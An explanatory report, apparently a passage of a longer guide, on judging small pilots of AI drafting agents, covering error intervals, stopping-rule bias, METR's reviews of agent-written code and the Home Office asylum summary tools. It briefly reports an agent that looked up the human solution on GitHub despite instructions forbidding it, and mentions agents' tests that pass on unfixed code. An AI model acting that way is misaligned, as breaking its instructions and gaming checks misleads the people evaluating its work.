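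In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They point out that a high limit means the series is too small to rule the danger out, not that the operation is more dangerous.

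One error in 24 cases is compatible with any true error rate from 0.1% to 21%. This range is the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact method. A batch of 24 would contain at least one error less than 2.5% of the time if the true rate were below 0.1%, and one error or none less than 2.5% of the time if it were above 21%. Over a year of about 1,250 eligible disputes, the range could mean anywhere from about one customer with a wrong answer to about 260.

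Many evaluations of language models calculate error bars with a simpler method that is very unreliable for batches this small. It takes the observed rate, p̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. On a 20-question test of tool use, the method produced some error bars that extended beyond 0% or 100% and others with zero width.

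They also ran 80,000 simulated tests, each with between 3 and 100 questions and a known true success rate. The normal method's intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse for a pilot that counts rare errors. If an agent's true error rate is 5%, the normal method's 95% interval from 24 cases will contain that rate only about 71% of the time, mainly because a batch without errors produces an interval from zero to zero.

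| Method, 95% two-sided | No errors in 24 | One error in 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4% to 12% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 14% | 0.1% to 21% |
| Wilson | 0% to 14% | 0.7% to 20% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.1% to 14% | 1% to 20% |

The exact limit for a clean batch is 14% here rather than 12% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact one wider than necessary. They accept that the normal method works when a test is large enough, but argue that it is hard to know in advance what size is enough and that the better methods are just as easy to use. Choosing among the last three rows would hardly affect the sponsor's decision, but the first row could mislead her because it puts the worst plausible rate after one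 error at 12% instead of about 20%.

A Bayesian interval can also use what the company knew before the batch. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge when an event has not yet occurred. It warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For example, a sponsor who sees no errors in 24 replies but budgets for the upper limit of 12% might reject a good agent.

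Prior evidence has to come from comparable cases, though. The water company's closed files all predated the April price change, so they could not show how the agent handles current prices. If the company had tested the agent on 100 of these files without an error and given them the same weight as live disputes, a clean batch of 24 would have brought the upper limit down to 2.4%, making the company more confident than the evidence justified.

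### How often the pause condition triggers

The water company set its pause at the second material error and its stop at the third by judgement, but it can calculate how these thresholds would perform at different true error rates. The chance of at least two errors in 24 cases is:

1 − (1 − p)²⁴ − 24p(1 − p)²³

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no errors and of exactly one error. The last column of the table assumes the run resumes after the pause with the same configuration.

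| True error rate | At least 1 error in 24 | At least 2 (pause) | At least 3 (stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 8% | 1% |
| 5% | 71% | 34% | 12% |
| 10% | 92% | 71% | 44% |
| 20% | over 99% | 97% | 89% |

The pause condition separates a good agent from a bad one fairly well. An agent that makes a material error in 2% of drafts will rarely trigger it, and one that does so in 20% almost always will. The condition is much less reliable between 5% and 10%, where many decisions will fall. A third of batches will pause at an error rate of 5%, and 29% will run to the end at 10%. To tell 5% from 10% with at most a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the company would need roughly 190 cases.

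Pausing at the first error would catch more bad agents, but it would also interrupt 38% of batches from an agent with a 2% error rate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a pause is. A false alarm causes little disruption if an investigation takes an afternoon and clerks can handle the waiting cases, but it causes much more if the team has to ask its supplier for logs and wait a week.

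In the first batch, the second error arrived at case 9. The probability of two or more errors in nine cases is 7% if the true error rate is 5%, 23% if it is 10% and 56% if it is 20%. The result is about eight times more likely with a 20% rate than with a 5% rate. That is good evidence of a problem, though an agent with a tolerable 5% rate would still produce this result about once in fourteen tries. A pause condition only has to be accurate enough to start an investigation at the right moments. Here, the pause gave the team leader time to find the outdated price schedule, so he didn't have to decide on the error count alone.

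### Why a paused batch misstates the error rate

Two errors in nine drafts is 22%, but that figure probably overstates the agent's error rate. The batch stopped because an error had just occurred. The errors may have clustered early by chance, and if the team leader had let the batch continue, the next few drafts might well have been sound and lowered the rate.

Suppose an agent's true error rate is 10% and the company runs many batches, stopping each at the second error or after 24 cases. If it divides errors by completed cases in each batch and averages the results, it gets about 16%, a bias of about 6 percentage points.

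Statisticians call sampling until a fixed number of events has occurred *inverse binomial sampling*. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) traces the stopping rule to Haldane in 1945. The usual correction leaves out the final case, since it was bound to be an error. Two errors in nine cases become one in eight, or 12.5%. A batch that reaches case 24 with fewer than two errors needs no correction. With this adjustment, the estimates average out to the true rate over many batches, though any single estimate remains very uncertain.

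Batches that finish without a pause have the opposite bias. They can contain at most one material error, so their measured error rate is always 0% or 4%, even if the true rate is 10%. The second batch's one error in 24 is therefore less reassuring, because a batch with more errors would have paused. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that some batch will finish without a pause. An agent with a 10% error rate has a 29% chance of finishing any one batch this way, but a 65% chance of finishing at least one of three.

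Cancer researchers face the same problem in *phase II trials*, which test whether a drug shrinks tumours in enough patients to justify a larger trial. Simon (1989), in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*, calculated designs that stop early if a drug looks useless. In one design, which happens to use the same numbers as the invented pilot, researchers treat nine patients and stop if none responds. Otherwise they continue to 24 patients and reject the drug if two or fewer of the 24 respond.

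Simon chose these numbers to separate a drug that works in 5% of patients from one that works in 25%, with at most a 10% chance of a wrong decision in either case. With the less effective drug, the trial has a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of ending after nine patients, and it uses 14.5 patients on average. With the more effective drug, there is a 7.5% chance of abandoning it at the same point.

Simon's trial stops when there are too few successes, whereas the water company's run pauses when there are too many errors, so the biases run in opposite directions. Porcher and Desseaux (2012) explain in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* that a drug with an unlucky first stage gets no chance to recover, which makes the observed response rate too low on average. They recommend an estimator that corrects for the stopping rule, and a different analysis for researchers who look only at trials that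 reached the second stage. The same applies to a company that looks only at its completed batches.

The designs also differ in how often someone checks the results. Simon limited his to two stages partly because a tumour's response may take weeks or months to assess, and it is awkward to suspend recruitment in the meantime. The water company knows the result of each draft within a day, so it can check after every case. Inao and Yokota (2023), in *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint*, propose a design for rare cancers that is closer to the company's situation. They fix the number of responders needed to declare success, monitor every patient, and calculate the error probabilities exactly. In their simulations, this design needed about as few patients on average as Simon's.

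A pilot team can still follow the order of steps in Simon's method. Before the trial, researchers name a rate they would reject and a rate they would welcome, decide how often they can tolerate mistaking one for the other, and only then work out the number of cases. Simon notes that the designs also suit pilots that count toxic effects, which are closer to material errors. He warns against a very small first stage when patients vary widely, because the earliest ones may be unrepresentative. A team that relaxed after nine clean disputes would likewise be relying on too few early cases.

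### Similar cases and repeated runs

Twenty-four disputes provide 24 independent pieces of evidence only if knowing the result of one tells us nothing about the next. This fails when several disputes come from the same billing run or depend on the same document. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases from each source, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike cases from the same source are than cases from different sources. It runs from 0, when they are no more alike, to 1, when cases from the same source always give the same result. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same amount of information.

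In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked how well such calculations predict the precision of language-model tests. One test used school mathematics questions generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. The score on 100 questions typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws of questions when each question came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The variants were so alike (ρ around 0.74) that most of them added little information.

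Programming tasks from the same software project resembled each other much less, with ρ around 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects provided only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Suppose the water company's 24 disputes came from six billing runs, four from each. They would be worth about 22 independent cases if disputes from the same run resembled each other as little as the programming tasks did, but only seven or eight if they were as alike as the mathematics questions. If all four disputes from a run always succeeded or failed together, the company would effectively have six cases, and its chance of seeing a one-in-twenty fault would fall from 71% to 26%.

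A batch drawn from very few sources cannot show how alike its cases are. Qiu tried to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole projects from the tasks already drawn. With tasks from two projects, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. That information had to come from earlier results on other sources. A company running its first pilot has few such results, but it can at least record which documents each draft relies on.

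All eight drafts in the second batch that needed a price gave the correct one, but all eight used the same tariff schedule, so they are closer to one test repeated eight times than to eight separate tests. Even if the cases were independent, eight correct drafts could not rule out a 31% error rate in drafts that need a price.

Running a single case repeatedly is an extreme form of running similar cases. An agent can produce a correct draft from a customer's file on one run and a wrong draft from the same file on the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes two ways to measure this. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time.

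A draft-only pilot should normally run each case once and count the first draft. In live use each dispute will get one draft, so one run per case measures what the company will experience. If staff could run a case up to three times and stop when they liked the result, an agent that is right half the time would appear to succeed in 88% of cases. Running all 24 cases three times would triple the checking, but with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between runs of the same case, the 72 drafts would provide only as much evidence as 36 independent ones.

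Rerunning a case is more useful after a repair. If a fault appears in half of a case's runs, one clean rerun proves little, because it would happen half the time even if the repair had done nothing. Five clean reruns in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

### Choosing the number for the purpose

Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The water company's batch falls within that range but serves a different purpose. Developers use Anthropic's kind of task set to check whether a change has improved the agent. Early changes often have large effects, so a small set is enough to detect them. If a new instruction raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, the score on 24 tasks will rise from about 12 to about 22. An improvement from 95% to 98% would add less than one task on average. Anthropic says more mature agents may need larger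 and harder sets.

The company also cannot use a set of past failures to estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary work. The set contains cases already known to be difficult, so an agent might fail half of them and still handle most customers' disputes correctly. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, the company needs consecutive cases, such as its 24 disputes. After the pilot, it can add the disputes with material errors to the developers' collection, which the team reruns after each change.

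The water company's calculation also applies to an auditor who samples 25 payments to check whether a manager approved each one. Even if all 25 were approved, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missing approvals is 11%. If she draws her sample at random from a whole year of payments, it can represent every season, while the company's consecutive disputes all come from one summer.

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends basing a pilot's size on its stated purpose rather than a rule of thumb. If the sponsor wants to find common faults and learn how long checking takes, 24 disputes are a reasonable number. If she wants evidence that fewer than 1% of drafts contain a material error, she needs about 300 drafts with no such errors. She could collect these during live use with review, where a clerk still checks every reply. At five eligible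 disputes a day, that would take about twelve weeks, if nobody changes the agent in the meantime.

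## Software changes drafted by an agent: METR's review of 18 real tasks

An error rate depends on how the work is checked as well as on the number of cases. Software is a good field for studying this because programmers already check much of their work automatically. A *unit test* is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. An agent's code may pass every test and still not be a good draft.

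METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this assumption on a batch about as large as the water company's. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had an agent draft code for 18 real tasks, ran tests on the code, and then had people judge whether the projects could use it.

### How METR ran the review

Fifteen of the tasks came from stdlib-js, an open-source JavaScript library of eight million lines, and three came from Hypothesis, an open-source Python library of about 100,000 lines. The projects' own developers had already completed the tasks during an earlier experiment on whether AI speeds up programming, so METR knew how long each one had taken. The times ranged from 20 minutes to four hours and averaged 1.3 hours.

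Tasks were eligible only if the human developer had written unit tests for them, and the shortest were chosen first. This rule leaves little room for hand-picking tasks, but it favours short ones with clear requirements, so the agent might do worse on a project's ordinary workload.

All 18 cases were already closed, so this was a retrospective test rather than a draft-only pilot. The agent also had internet access and could upload its changes, though only to a separate copy of each project. It had basic tools for searching, reading and editing files. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so its success rates are now out of date.

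The agent could not see the human developers' tests, which made it hard to write code just to pass them. Its instructions prohibited looking at any code later than its starting point, but in several runs it found the human solution on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. METR excluded those runs. An organisation that tests an agent on closed customer disputes runs the same risk if the clerk's reply is still in the file, and removing the reply is safer than telling the agent to ignore it.

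METR randomly picked one run per task for human review. Its reviewers did not have time for three of the tasks, so they reviewed 15 drafts. For each draft, they answered five yes-or-no questions, one for each type of defect. A single yes meant the project could not use the draft as written.

### Four drafts passed the tests and none was usable

The agent's code passed every test in 38% of all runs (±19 percentage points). Of the 15 drafts that people scored, four passed the tests and none was usable as written. A fair comparison of test results with human review uses only these 15 drafts, because the 38% includes runs that nobody scored by hand.

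| Defect | 11 drafts that failed the tests | 4 drafts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 7 | 2 |

Every draft had at least three of the five defects. The tests were fairly good at detecting a faulty main function, although one draft with that defect passed. The other four defects were about as common in drafts that passed as in drafts that failed, so passing the tests was little indication of whether a draft had them. Only four drafts passed, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

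Zero usable out of 15 is compatible with a true usable share of up to 18%. METR first published a chart that wrongly gave the interval as zero to zero, and replaced it the next day.

Some of the defects may have come from the instructions rather than the model. The instructions did not mention the project's documentation, and 11 of the 13 drafts that needed documentation had inadequate documentation. They did tell the agent to run each project's formatting checks, but 11 of the 15 drafts still had formatting or typing errors. METR suggests that instructions written for each project, with good examples, might have closed part of the gap.

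### A draft that passed 26 tests

One task asked for a function that cuts text between two positions and counts characters as a reader sees them. A computer may store one emoji as several characters, so an ordinary cut can split it. The human developer had written 26 tests covering empty text, positions counted from the end, Hindi and Chinese words, and emojis with different skin tones.

The agent's function passed all 26 tests. METR considers it functionally identical to the human version, but METR's reviewer marked four defects. The agent had written too few tests, provided inadequate documentation and broken formatting rules. It had also written its own code for counting characters, although the project already had a function for this, and added input checks that the function didn't need. The reviewer estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these defects.

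Duplicate code does no harm at first, but if a developer later corrects the shared counting function, the agent's copy won't change, and with so few tests, developers may not notice.

A review sheet with the single question "Is it correct?" would record this draft as a success. The sheet needs one line for the result of the automatic check and another for whether the organisation can use the draft without changes. The water company would need both lines if it automated part of its checking, because a program could confirm that every amount in a reply matches the account even if the reply left out the customer's right to a bank refund.

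Another draft was a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version skipped empty places and returned the list afterwards, while the human version did neither. The reviewer could not tell which version was right, because the task description did not specify this behavior and the six tests did not cover it, and so recorded no functional defect. A review sheet should let a checker mark such a point as unclear, because a difference from the accepted answer is not always an error.

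### Minutes needed to repair a draft

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 drafts usable. The four drafts that passed the tests would need an average of 26 minutes each, and at least 15 minutes. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours per task, so a draft that passed its tests would still leave about a third of the work.

These repair times describe the agent's work more fairly than the count of usable drafts, which was zero out of 15 even though many drafts had much of the work done. Repair time also ranks drafts differently from the tests. One draft for Hypothesis failed two tests because it ignored settings that users had registered for a type of data. The reviewer estimated that the repair would take 20 minutes, compared with 30 for the list function, which had passed its tests.

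A draft saves time only if reading and repairing it takes less time than doing the work from scratch. If repair takes 42 of the roughly 78 minutes the work would need from scratch, a developer has about 36 minutes to read the draft and find its faults and still save time. The review gives no figure for reading time. In the earlier experiment, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, and METR thinks the unfinished parts of such drafts help explain why.

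The repair times are rough estimates that reviewers made by comparing each draft with the human solution, without the original developers' involvement. The minutes that checkers enter on a pilot's review sheet are a better measure of repair time.

### What the projects' own maintainers accepted

The reviewers in 2025 were METR's own researchers, who may have been stricter or more lenient than the projects' maintainers, the developers who decide which changes are accepted. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The changes addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks with automatic tests.

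METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers who wrote which change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Some rejections of AI changes must therefore be due to the reviewer rather than the draft, so METR divided the acceptance rates by 0.68. After this correction, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were still not good enough. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the correction.

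Inconsistent reviewing on this scale cannot explain the 2025 result, because reviewers who accept two-thirds of good drafts will almost never reject 15 in a row.

The water company could do the same by adding a few sound replies from its own clerks to the checkers' queue. It would then learn how often checkers reject good work, which it cannot learn from planted errors.

The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because the code passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke something else. On a form, they recorded their reason, the review time, how long they would need to write the change from scratch, and how close the draft was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes scored 80% or more for progress, but the maintainers accepted only 68%, so much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing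 touches.

A failed test was more informative than a passed one. The maintainers also reviewed failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. METR did not choose these changes at random, so they are only limited evidence for letting an automatic check send back the drafts that fail, so that people can spend their time on the ones that pass. A pilot would still have to count the failed drafts in its results.

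The two reviews are too different to show a trend. The human solutions in the later one changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. In the later review, METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a defect that all four passing drafts had in 2025. It told them the changes had passed an automatic check, which may have made them more trusting.

In both reviews the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the projects' standards. The same caution applies to any pilot that counts first drafts.

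### Acceptance criteria written in advance

Newer work keeps the maintainers' standards but no longer has a person read every draft. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 150 tasks for which maintainers wrote beforehand what would make a change acceptable. A criterion is a *blocker* if a maintainer would refuse any change that fails it. Programs check some criteria and a language model judges the rest.

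One task was to route every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

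Lu and colleagues also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code and require them to fail, because a test that passes there too cannot show that the agent fixed anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' repairs to slow software and found that, in most of them, the tests that projects accepted also passed on the unrepaired code. The water company could test an automatic check the same way, by giving it the draft with the £162.00 credit and seeing whether it flags the sum.

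Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports a best score of 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5, followed by 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither figure is the share of usable changes, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, so the share that cleared every blocker is at least as high as the score. Cognition sells a coding agent and designed the tasks to be hard. Independent confirmation is scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarizes the previous version in *FrontierCode 1.1*, but takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard.

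In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle problems in the original changes. Accepted human work can be wrong, which is a good reason to compare a draft with the source records rather than with a clerk's past reply.

### Work with lower standards

Both projects in the 2025 review are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation, formatting and tests. Many teams would accept drafts that these projects would reject. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, which found that projects accepted about 81% of 25,264 agent-written changes on GitHub from May to July 2025.

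This high rate is compatible with METR's zero. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and in most cases one developer read the change, made any necessary fixes and accepted it. The 81% therefore includes repaired drafts, whereas METR's zero counts only drafts that were usable as written. Raida and Hou also did not track changes after acceptance, so a change that a project later had to undo still counts as a success.

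The study can't show whether a second reviewer would help, because changes handled by one person involved a different mix of work from those handled by several. Projects accepted 81.2% of the former and 80.3% of the latter. According to Help Net Security, new features were the most common type of change with one reviewer, and repairs were the most common with several.

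## Asylum interview summaries checked by the UK Home Office

A person has to compare a summary of an asylum interview with the transcript, because there is no test for it like those programmers can run on draft code before anyone reads it. In a 2024 trial, the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, had specialists check every summary. After it gave the summary tool to all caseworkers in 2026, specialists checked only a small sample.

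The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on claimants' home countries. Both tools do less than an agent, since they only write text for a caseworker, who still makes the decision. Caseworkers also logged whatever cases they handled over several weeks, rather than working through a fixed batch.

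### What the caseworker reads

An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker reads it with the other documents in the case, looks up the policy on the claimant's country and decides whether to grant asylum. The summary is meant to help caseworkers get to know a case quickly or return to one they have put aside. They must still read all the evidence and case notes before they decide, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026).

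Leaving a detail out of a summary can change a decision, even if every sentence in the summary is true. Suppose a woman says on page 6 of her transcript that the police detained her at a demonstration and released her the next morning, and on page 46 that officers came to her mother's house looking for her after she had left the country. If the summary includes the arrest but not the later visit, the police seem to have lost interest in her. A caseworker who relies on the summary may conclude that she can safely go home.

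### How the trials ran

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged in the comparison group | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
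| Would continue using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Each trial took place in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available, and the evaluation warns that they may not represent the others. It does not report that caseworkers were randomly assigned to the two groups, so one group may have been more experienced. For the policy search, it found that both groups handled a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. It reports no such comparison for the summaries, where a few unusually long transcripts could have affected the times.

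The 23 minutes saved on reviewing a transcript are a 32% reduction, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. With the policy search, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The evaluation relied on caseworkers' own reports, so memory errors may affect these figures.

### How screening changed the results

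Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did. They removed 9% for inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This protected claimants, and the 9% figure is the evaluation's best evidence of the quality of the tool's unchecked output. But it includes only summaries whose faults the specialists noticed, and the evaluation doesn't state their criteria or report a second check of their work.

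The other results are for the tool and the specialists combined. The 23-minute saving excludes the time specialists spent screening. If the removed summaries saved nothing and the average excludes them, the saving across all summaries falls to about 21 minutes. The tool would then save staff time overall only if screening took less than that per summary. That seems unlikely for a careful check, since caseworkers who had a summary still needed about 49 minutes to review a transcript.

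Without screening, the department would save the specialists' time, but about one caseworker in eleven would receive a summary that the specialists would have removed. A caseworker who noticed the fault would lose time finding out what the claimant said, but one who missed it might work as fast as with a sound summary, so average times cannot show whether the faults did harm.

Screening probably made caseworkers more confident too. Of the people using summaries that had passed the check, 23% were not fully confident in the information. Critics of the tool often cite this figure, but it probably means six people, if it comes from the same 26 survey replies as the other percentages. More than half of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase did not reply. In the second phase only six of 45 replied, and the evaluators excluded their answers.

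In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reports the 42% as the share who received "correct information", which confuses amount with accuracy. Caseworkers can judge whether a summary feels too short, but they have to compare it with the transcript to judge its accuracy.

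The evaluation also concludes that the summaries did not affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers scored a sample from each group on Calibre, the department's quality system, and found similar results. They attributed none of the failures to the tool. The evaluation does not give the size of the sample, but even a review of all 429 logged cases would have left a margin of about 11 percentage points either way if half of the decisions passed, which was roughly the pass rate at the time. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, found that 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate fall in quality. It also did not test decisions made with the summaries that specialists had removed.

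If the water company had a supervisor remove bad drafts before its checkers saw them, it would also have to record the time the supervisor spent doing so. If it later dropped the supervisor to save money, the pilot's results would no longer apply.

### What a reference to the transcript can expose

None of the trial summaries showed where in the transcript their information came from. The designers left references out to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Later versions could add references, according to the evaluation.

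If a summary cites page 6 of the transcript for the statement that police held the woman overnight, a checker can compare the statement with that page. A checker who splits the summary into single statements can do this for each one. Without page numbers, the checker has to search the whole transcript and, if busy, may trust the statement without checking it.

Like the water company's line-by-line check, references are much less useful for finding omissions. The summary does not mention the visit on page 46, so it gives no reference for it. The checker could follow every reference and still approve a summary that leaves out the most important fact in the case.

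To find the omission, she has to start from the transcript. She could list the facts relevant to the woman's safety before opening the summary, then check whether the summary includes each one. Software could mark the pages that the summary doesn't cite, although even a good summary will skip many pages. Either way, someone has to read those uncited pages, so checking for omissions takes much longer than following references.

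The policy search did provide references, and its design required caseworkers to open the full policy note before using the information. Caseworkers reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of those surveyed were confident that it represented the notes accurately. Nobody appears to have screened its answers in advance, so these figures reflect normal use more closely than those for the summaries. But they too measure confidence, and the evaluation does not report how many answers were wrong.

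### From checking every summary to checking a sample

The evaluation recommended that the department fix the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitor them closely in the early stages and evaluate them again after deployment. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, reports that all decision-makers had access to the policy search from July 2025. The department had planned to introduce the summaries in January 2026, but they went live on 27 April.

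Between April and July, the department's specialists checked 203 summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first review. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of them (15% of the original sample) failed again. Both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

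If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, a first-review failure rate of 22% is compatible with a true rate of 17% to 28%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the trial's 9%. But the two figures are based on different standards. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's current marking rules from a freedom of information reply. A summary fails if specialists find it no use for getting to know the case, or if it scores two or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score.

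In the trial, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The summary of the woman's interview could now pass, because everything in it is true and it gives a useful introduction to her case. The failure rate may therefore understate how often summaries leave out important information, which is the problem that matters most. The rate may also include summaries that specialists would have accepted as accurate in 2024 but now consider unhelpful, so the rise from 9% to 22% does not prove that the tool became less accurate.

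Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered about 0.3% of summaries. It assumes about 70,000 cases over four months, but the summaries were available for only about three months. Three months at the same rate would give roughly 53,000 cases, of which the checks would cover about 0.4%. The Home Office has not disclosed the number of summaries.

A random sample of 203 summaries is large enough to give a reliable estimate of a common fault, even though it is a small share of the total. The greater problem is that nearly all the other summaries reach caseworkers without a specialist's check. If 15% are unfit for use, caseworkers receive about 150 unfit summaries in every thousand unchecked ones. According to Illingworth, caseworkers sent seven reports in four months to the inbox for problems with the tool. They either overlook most faults or do not report them, so a pilot should not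 treat the number of complaints as a count of errors.

The policy search now receives even less checking. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this had ended, as Electronic Immigration Network reports.

There is also no clear evidence that the tools have sped up asylum decisions overall. Open Rights Group found that initial decisions per month since April 2026 averaged about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staff turnover and a smaller backlog could explain much of this, so it isn't proof that the summaries slow people down. Still, minutes saved in a trial may not lead to more decisions.

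### The critics and the department's reply

Critics responded soon after the department published the evaluation. Laura Smith of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants told Context that the government should invest in well-trained decision-makers instead. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, argued that human control offers limited protection if the human relies on an inaccurate summary.

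Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, calls on the department to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It also objects that the department does not tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their interviews. Alsherif and Deen add that claimants cannot see or correct these summaries. This matters especially for omissions, because the woman in the example would notice at once that the police visit was missing.

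Open Rights Group, a critic of the tools, commissioned a legal opinion from three barristers, who concluded that aspects of the tools' use are probably unlawful. The published record of the dispute shows no court endorsing that opinion. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about how it evaluated the trials, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little beyond the short published evaluation to help them judge the 9% figure.

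Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) includes the department's reply that trained caseworkers make every decision and use AI only to navigate interview records and policy information. The department also promises to publish updated evaluations. Norris also points to a routine quality check of whether caseworkers considered all the documents in a case.

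If caseworkers read every transcript in full, they have a real chance of catching a bad summary. They may still save time, because a reader who already knows the outline can work faster. But Alsherif and Deen note that caseworkers do not have to verify the summary against the transcript, and the routine check does not cover this step. Working conditions also make careful reading less likely. In Tuckett's survey of 252 caseworkers, 84% said senior managers put quantity before quality.

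Caseworkers also overlook facts without the tools, which is the strongest argument for using them. Tuckett's inspectors found decisions in which caseworkers had recorded or assessed relevant facts poorly, and a good summary might help with that. The trial did not measure whether caseworkers missed fewer facts with a summary than without one.

The inspector has not confirmed an inspection but has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, Bot Mutiny reports. The Home Office is also developing an assistant to help caseworkers write letters, according to *Asylum*, another of its written answers to Parliament. Claimants will at least be able to read and challenge those letters.

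## Summaries of hospital records: a tested review sheet and claim-by-claim checking

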